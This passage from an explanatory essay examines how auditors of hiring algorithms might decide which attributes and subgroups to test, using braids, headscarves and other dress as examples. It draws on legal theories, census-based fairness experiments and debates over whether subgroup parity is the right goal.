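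A closed list also leaves courts to decide how closely a trait must be tied to a listed ground. European Futures' *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe* points out that the EU's Court of Justice has refused to treat a person's country of birth as a proxy for ethnic origin. If birthplace is not tied closely enough, a claimant can't be sure that a court would accept hairstyle.

Other lists are open, such as the Universal Declaration's, which ends with "or other status" and so allows a court to add grounds. The case for openness is stronger now that software can sort people in ways no legislator foresaw, for instance by web browser or house number. Gerards (2022), a legal scholar, says EU law has limited openness and warns that it does not cover new patterns of discrimination by socio-economic status or "dominant body norms". Those norms could include ideas about which hair looks professional.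 Zuiderveen Borgesius, who studies discrimination law and AI, notes that many statutes do not protect poor people.

An open list of protected attributes includes a catch-all such as "other status". Every selection treats people differently on some ground, so the list forbids nothing definite until a court decides which differences an employer must justify. That can work for a judge, because the claimant names the trait. An auditor usually has no claimant, and the data has no column for "other status". Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests that sector-specific rules may be needed, and these would be easier to audit. For example, a rule for insurers could name house numbers, and a rule for employers could name hairstyles.

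### Rules about what makes a trait special

Philosophers and legal theorists have tried to state what protected attributes have in common, so that this shared feature can justify adding others to the list.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen limits group discrimination to socially salient groups. A group is socially salient if seeing someone as a member affects how people treat each other in many areas of life. Race meets this test, but eye colour doesn't, and neither do Kong's West Coast graduates, since few people outside recruitment would think of them as a type. An employer who rejected everyone with green eyes would harm them for no good reason, yet this definition would not count that as group discrimination. It is also unclear whether a combination of attributes must itself be salient or whether salient parts are enough. If the combination must be salient, a subgroup could lose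 protection because few people notice it, which is the problem Crenshaw described.

Tarunabh Khaitan, a legal theorist, sets two conditions for protecting a trait. It must divide people into groups of which at least one is substantially worse off than another. It must also be either something people cannot control or a choice so valuable that nobody should have to give it up. The second condition explains why religion belongs beside race even though people can convert. It also improves on the reasoning of American courts that refused to protect braids because hair can be changed, since a changeable trait can still be a valuable choice. The risk is that protection will depend on motive. A woman who wears braids to honour her heritage would have a better claim than one who wears them to save time, although the employer treats both the same. A court could avoid this by valuing the choice of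 how to wear one's natural hair, whatever the person's reasons.

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, or treats them as having lower moral worth. Whether an act demeans depends on context and the group's history, so an employer can demean someone without intending to. Her account explains why telling a Black woman that locs "tend to get messy" differs from telling a white man to take off his tie. It is much less useful for auditing software, because selection rates do not measure disrespect. A joint proxy inside a model could also deny a group thousands of jobs without conveying any message that people could recognise as demeaning.

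Solanke's proposal to base the law on stigma has a practical advantage, because researchers can measure stigma. Koval and Rosette did something close to this when they asked people to rate the professionalism of women with different hair. An auditor could collect similar ratings for twenty hairstyles and garments, then check the software only for those that people rate poorly. Solanke has argued that body weight should qualify for protection on the basis of stigma. The objection is that this test is too broad, since people also stigmatise smokers, former prisoners and poor spellers, and an employer may sometimes have a good reason to care about these traits. The law would need a further rule for deciding which stigmas are unjust.

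Kong would begin with structures of oppression, such as racism and sexism, and ask how they enter software. If a program makes the most errors on Black women's faces, she would look beyond the missing photographs to the poorly paid workers who collected them and the development teams that noticed nothing. This approach can reveal why a category is missing from the data. But her own dilemma still applies, because racism, sexism, class oppression and ableism all intersect, and someone has to decide which of them to examine. If Kong can use history to justify stopping somewhere, so can an auditor with a list of attributes. She deliberately offers questions for researchers instead of a single method, so two auditors using her approach would be unlikely to agree on a list.

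### Groups that software creates

Some groups exist only because a model sorts people into them. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter gives dog owners and sad teenagers as examples, and other groups have no name. People usually don't know they are in such a group and couldn't leave it. Wachter calls this "artificial immutability". In her view, the traits that define these groups work like immutable ones in practice, because people cannot control a criterion that is hidden, vague or constantly changing.

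Her theory covers cases that theories based on social salience and stigma miss, since people can't stigmatise a group they have never heard of. But it may cover too much, because almost any complex model creates hidden groups, including models that predict accurately and harm no disadvantaged group. In such cases, the problem for a rejected applicant may be the lack of an explanation, which a transparency rule could provide. The theory also adds little for hair and dress, which people can see and name.

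### Letting the data choose

An auditor might be able to avoid these disputes by testing which attributes matter. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) used 2018 California data from a US Census Bureau survey. They trained an ordinary neural network and five fairness methods to predict, for example, people's income or whether their commute took more than 20 minutes.

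In one experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the labels that models received for Asian and Pacific Islander people. The labels put them in one group, in two (Asian and Pacific Islander) or in more than ten, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Japanese. In every case, the researchers measured fairness across the finest labels, using the largest gap between groups in the true positive rate, which is the rate at which a model correctly predicts the favourable outcome for people who have it.

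Training on the finest labels did not always give the smallest gap. On the commuting data, the smallest gap, about 3 percentage points, came from the method of Kearns and colleagues with only two labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that very small groups give a model too few examples to learn from, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from being treated as one.

Wang and colleagues also tested how to handle people who gave their race as "Other". In the 2000 census, 97% of people in this category also identified as Hispanic, which suggests treating it as a separate group. Doing so often worked best for predicting employment. For predicting income, two of the methods did better when the researchers moved each person in the category to the racial group of the most similar person in the data. They advise extreme caution with such reassignment, which could, for example, put a non-binary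 person in the wrong gender category.

A further test looked for something like an interaction. The researchers trained models on one group at a time and then measured how well each model ranked Black women, on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect:

| Prediction | Trained on Black women | Trained on Black men | Trained on white women | Trained on white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 | 75 | 77 | 76 |
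| Public health insurance | 74 | 73 | 71 | 72 |
| Commuting time | 67 | 64 | 63 | 59 |

For income, the choice of training group made little difference. For health insurance, a model trained on a mixture of Black men and white women learned almost everything it could about Black women. For commuting, even the best mixture fell short, so the data on the separate groups lacked some information specific to the combination. The margins of error are one or two points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

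Wang and colleagues recommend choosing the labels for training by experiment but evaluating the result at the finest level possible. This is good advice for auditors, but they can only evaluate attributes that someone recorded, and the census survey does not ask about hair. Wang and colleagues also dropped Asian and Pacific Islander groups with fewer than 300 people, which is a sensible precaution but also the kind of cut-off by size that Kong criticises.

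Data can show that a trait affects a prediction, but not that penalising people for it is wrong. If the recorded ratings reflect managers' bias against braids, a model that used hairstyle would score better on a test of accuracy.

### Four traits under each rule

Suppose four employers each reject applicants because of one trait. One rejects Black women with braids, another anyone in a headscarf, another anyone in a business suit (because its founders find suits stuffy), and another anyone with green eyes. The rules would treat them roughly like this:

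| Rule | Braids on Black women | Headscarf | Business suit | Green eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list, such as Title VII | Usually not covered | Covered as religion | Not covered | Not covered |
| Open list | Covered | Covered | Depends on the employer's reasons | Depends on the employer's reasons |
| Social salience | Covered through race and sex | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Immutability or valuable choice | Covered if styling one's hair is a valuable choice | Covered | Not covered | Immutable, but no group is worse off |
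| Demeaning treatment | Covered in most settings | Covered in most settings | Not covered | Not covered |
| Stigma | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Structures of oppression | Covered | Covered | Only if linked to class | Not covered |
| Selection by data | If recorded | If recorded | If recorded | If recorded |

The rules largely agree about the headscarf and the suit. Rules that object to any pointless distinction cover green eyes, but rules that protect disadvantaged groups do not. A closed list is almost the only rule that leaves out braids. The theories of salience, stigma, demeaning treatment and oppression all cover them, though for different reasons, so an auditor doesn't need to settle which theory is right before adding hair to the list. The choice between them would matter more for traits such as body weight or a regional accent.

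### Protecting dress for everyone or only in combination

If hair and dress should count, they can count in two ways, which people often confuse. Universal protection adds dress to the list of protected attributes, so that an employer may not disadvantage anyone because of it. Protection in combination lets employers consider dress, but not penalise the same dress more heavily in one protected group than in another.

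The District of Columbia comes close to universal protection. Its Human Rights Act lists "personal appearance" as a protected ground, including hairstyle and manner of dress. The protection applies equally to everyone, so a claimant doesn't have to prove a link between her braids and her race. However, to keep ordinary dress codes lawful, the act exempts standards that an employer applies uniformly for a reasonable business purpose. An employer could try to defend a ban on braids under that exemption.

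The start-up that dislikes suits shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose it selects 40% of applicants who wear a suit and 60% of those who don't, whatever their race. The employer in the earlier example, by contrast, marks down braids only on Black applicants.

| Approach | Start-up and suits | Employer and braids |
|---|---|---|
| Universal: compare everyone with the trait and everyone without it | 40% against 60%, fails | 40% against 53%, fails |
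| In combination: compare the penalty across races | 20 points for both races, passes | 20 points for Black applicants and none for white applicants, fails |

Dress codes can remain lawful under the combined approach because it compares the trait's effect across races. An auditor who compared only Black applicants with and without the trait would find a 20-point gap at both employers and would have to find against the start-up too. The combined approach requires a non-zero interaction contrast, whereas any effect of dress is enough under universal protection.

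Counting traits such as hair and dress only in combination with protected attributes also limits how many subgroups an audit has to test. New York's audits already use 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. Crossing each with 20 hairstyles and garments, one at a time, gives 280 subgroups, while allowing every combination of the 20 traits would give almost 15 million. An auditor who tests one trait at a time will miss a penalty that applies only to, say, a hooded sweatshirt worn with locs, and the 280 tests still need a correction for false alarms. But the task is finite, and the auditor can justify its limits.

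The approach has two gaps. It misses an employer that rejects everyone with braids, whatever their race, so the auditor must also compare overall selection rates by race. Some comparison groups are also too small, since few white applicants wear braids and hardly any non-Muslim applicants wear a Muslim headscarf. In such cases, the auditor needs an experiment with invented applicants or a comparison with something similar, such as other religious headwear.

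### Objections to examining dress within groups

One objection is that the combined approach treats groups unequally, because a Black woman could complain about a penalty for braids but a white man could not complain about a penalty for his ponytail. This is true of a law that protects only specified groups, or only styles associated with them, but not of the interaction test, which works in both directions. The test would also detect an employer who rejected white men with ponytails but accepted Black men with them. It gives no remedy to someone whose employer dislikes ponytails on everybody, but this limit follows from allowing dress codes and applies to people of every race.

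The need for sensitive data is a more serious problem. To calculate the contrast, an auditor must know both an applicant's race and her hairstyle, and a record that she wears a headscarf usually reveals her religion. Simson and colleagues note that the EU's data protection law restricts the use of data on religion and health, which makes auditing harder. They examined 36 datasets common in fairness research and found that none recorded religion or belief. Privacy law can't be the only reason, since researchers also ignored available attributes, such as measures of wealth.

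An auditor can reduce the intrusion by testing the software with invented applicants, because varying the hair in an artificial photograph requires no information about a real person. Such a test shows whether the software penalises braids, but finding out how many actual applicants lost a job because of them requires keeping records.

An audit can also write stereotypes into its own categories. If its form lists braids under "Black women" and headscarves under "Muslims", it treats each group as having a typical look. Decker, Wegner and Leicht-Scholten, in *Challenging “Subgroup Fairness”*, argue more generally that fixed attributes turn fluid identities into supposedly objective facts and can reinforce stigma by presenting some people as needing protection. Wang (2025) describes a related mistake in a benchmark for language models, which took stereotypes about particular groups, such as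 the idea that women don't belong in science and engineering, and applied every one of them to every group. The benchmark therefore included a "stereotype" that Asians don't belong in those fields, which is close to the opposite of the real one.

Assigning traits to groups in advance risks stereotyping, but ignoring how traits and groups are linked produces tests that make no sense. An auditor can record the same list of hairstyles for every applicant and check whether a penalty differs by race, but still needs knowledge of particular groups to decide which styles to list.

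Decker and colleagues propose working with the people affected to develop personas, which are fictional characters with several identities, goals and habits. One existing persona, made for a learning platform for women in technology, is an ambitious mother of two whose husband works part-time and who dislikes gender stereotypes. A group of Black women could use a persona to point out that changing braids before an interview takes hours and costs money, which an auditor might not know. Personas are therefore a good source of combinations to test, but they can't replace the test, because a fictional character has no selection rate. The researchers also acknowledge that personas are costly to make and can reproduce stereotypes.

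### Is parity between subgroups the right goal?

All these proposals help an auditor choose which groups to compare. Some critics, on opposite sides of the debate, object to the comparison itself.

Some critics think parity is too strict a requirement. If the share of qualified people really differs between groups, the employer must use a different cut-off for each group to equalize selection rates, and a better candidate in one group may lose to a weaker one in another. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* describes this objection as "latent affirmative action". Adding subgroups increases the number of cut-offs. An employer can also achieve parity cynically by choosing the best applicants from one group and random applicants from another, then pointing out that the randomly chosen ones perform poorly.

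In *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, Foulds and Pan reply that the objection depends on the assumption that the data measure merit fairly. Foulds and colleagues had already disputed that assumption when they proposed differential fairness. Foulds and Pan concede that parity is the wrong measure where there is evidence of legitimate differences in ability. Where the main harm comes from wrong predictions, they recommend comparing error rates instead. To limit the accuracy lost by enforcing parity, they suggest keeping accuracy to at least about 95% of its level before the correction.

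Foulds and Pan also consider what to do when nobody knows whether a gap is fair. Correcting a fair gap harms the advantaged group, while leaving an unfair gap harms the disadvantaged one, which usually has fewer resources to absorb the loss. They conclude that correcting the gap does less expected harm if an unfair cause is at least as likely as a fair one. This argument works for groups with a known history of disadvantage, but it works badly for Kong's two groups of Asian men, because it isn't clear which of them is disadvantaged in society at large. In very small subgroups, the gap may be due only to chance. The argument therefore supports parity for Black women with braids, but not for every possible combination of attributes.

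Kong thinks parity is too weak a standard for fairness. She imagines a philosophy graduate programme with 30 white male applicants and 3 Black women. Admitting a third of each group would satisfy parity, but the programme would take ten white men and one Black woman, leaving the field's demographic makeup as it was. According to a survey she cites, Black people received 1.1% of US philosophy doctorates, compared with 8.8% of all doctorates. She argues that fairness might require admitting two or all three of the Black women.

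In the United States this remedy now faces a legal obstacle, because the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023. The example can also be read as a shortage of applicants, since the admission rates are equal but only three Black women applied. Kong herself blames the lack of mentors and departments' neglect of topics such as Black feminist thought. If the programme changed those things and 15 Black women applied, a rate of one in three would admit five of them. Requiring equal selection rates doesn't prevent such changes, but an audit of those rates would not reveal the need for them.

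It would also miss harms in which nobody allocates anything. Kong cites Safiya Noble, who studies information and race, on a Google image search for unprofessional hairstyles for work that returned pictures of Black women, while a search for professional ones returned white women. No applicant lost a job at that moment, so there was no selection rate to compare, although recruiters who saw the pictures might later judge applicants by them. Kong accepts that more equal outcomes are desirable but objects to treating them as all that fairness requires, and the search results support her objection.

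The census experiments give auditors another reason to keep checking once a gap is small. On the income data, the largest gap in true positive rates between Black and white men and women was 13.9 percentage points before correction. Four of the five fairness methods reduced it to between 2.8 and 6.7 points, and the fifth increased it. Under every method, the group with the lowest share of high earners in the data still ranked, on average, below the group with the highest. Wang and colleagues recommend that auditors report this order as well as the size of the gap, because small disadvantages that always fall on the same group can accumulate. Suppose one group passes each of six screening stages 77% of the time and another passes each 80% of the time. The impact ratio at each stage is 0.96, but after all six, 21% of the first group and 26% of the second remain, and the ratio is just below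 four-fifths.
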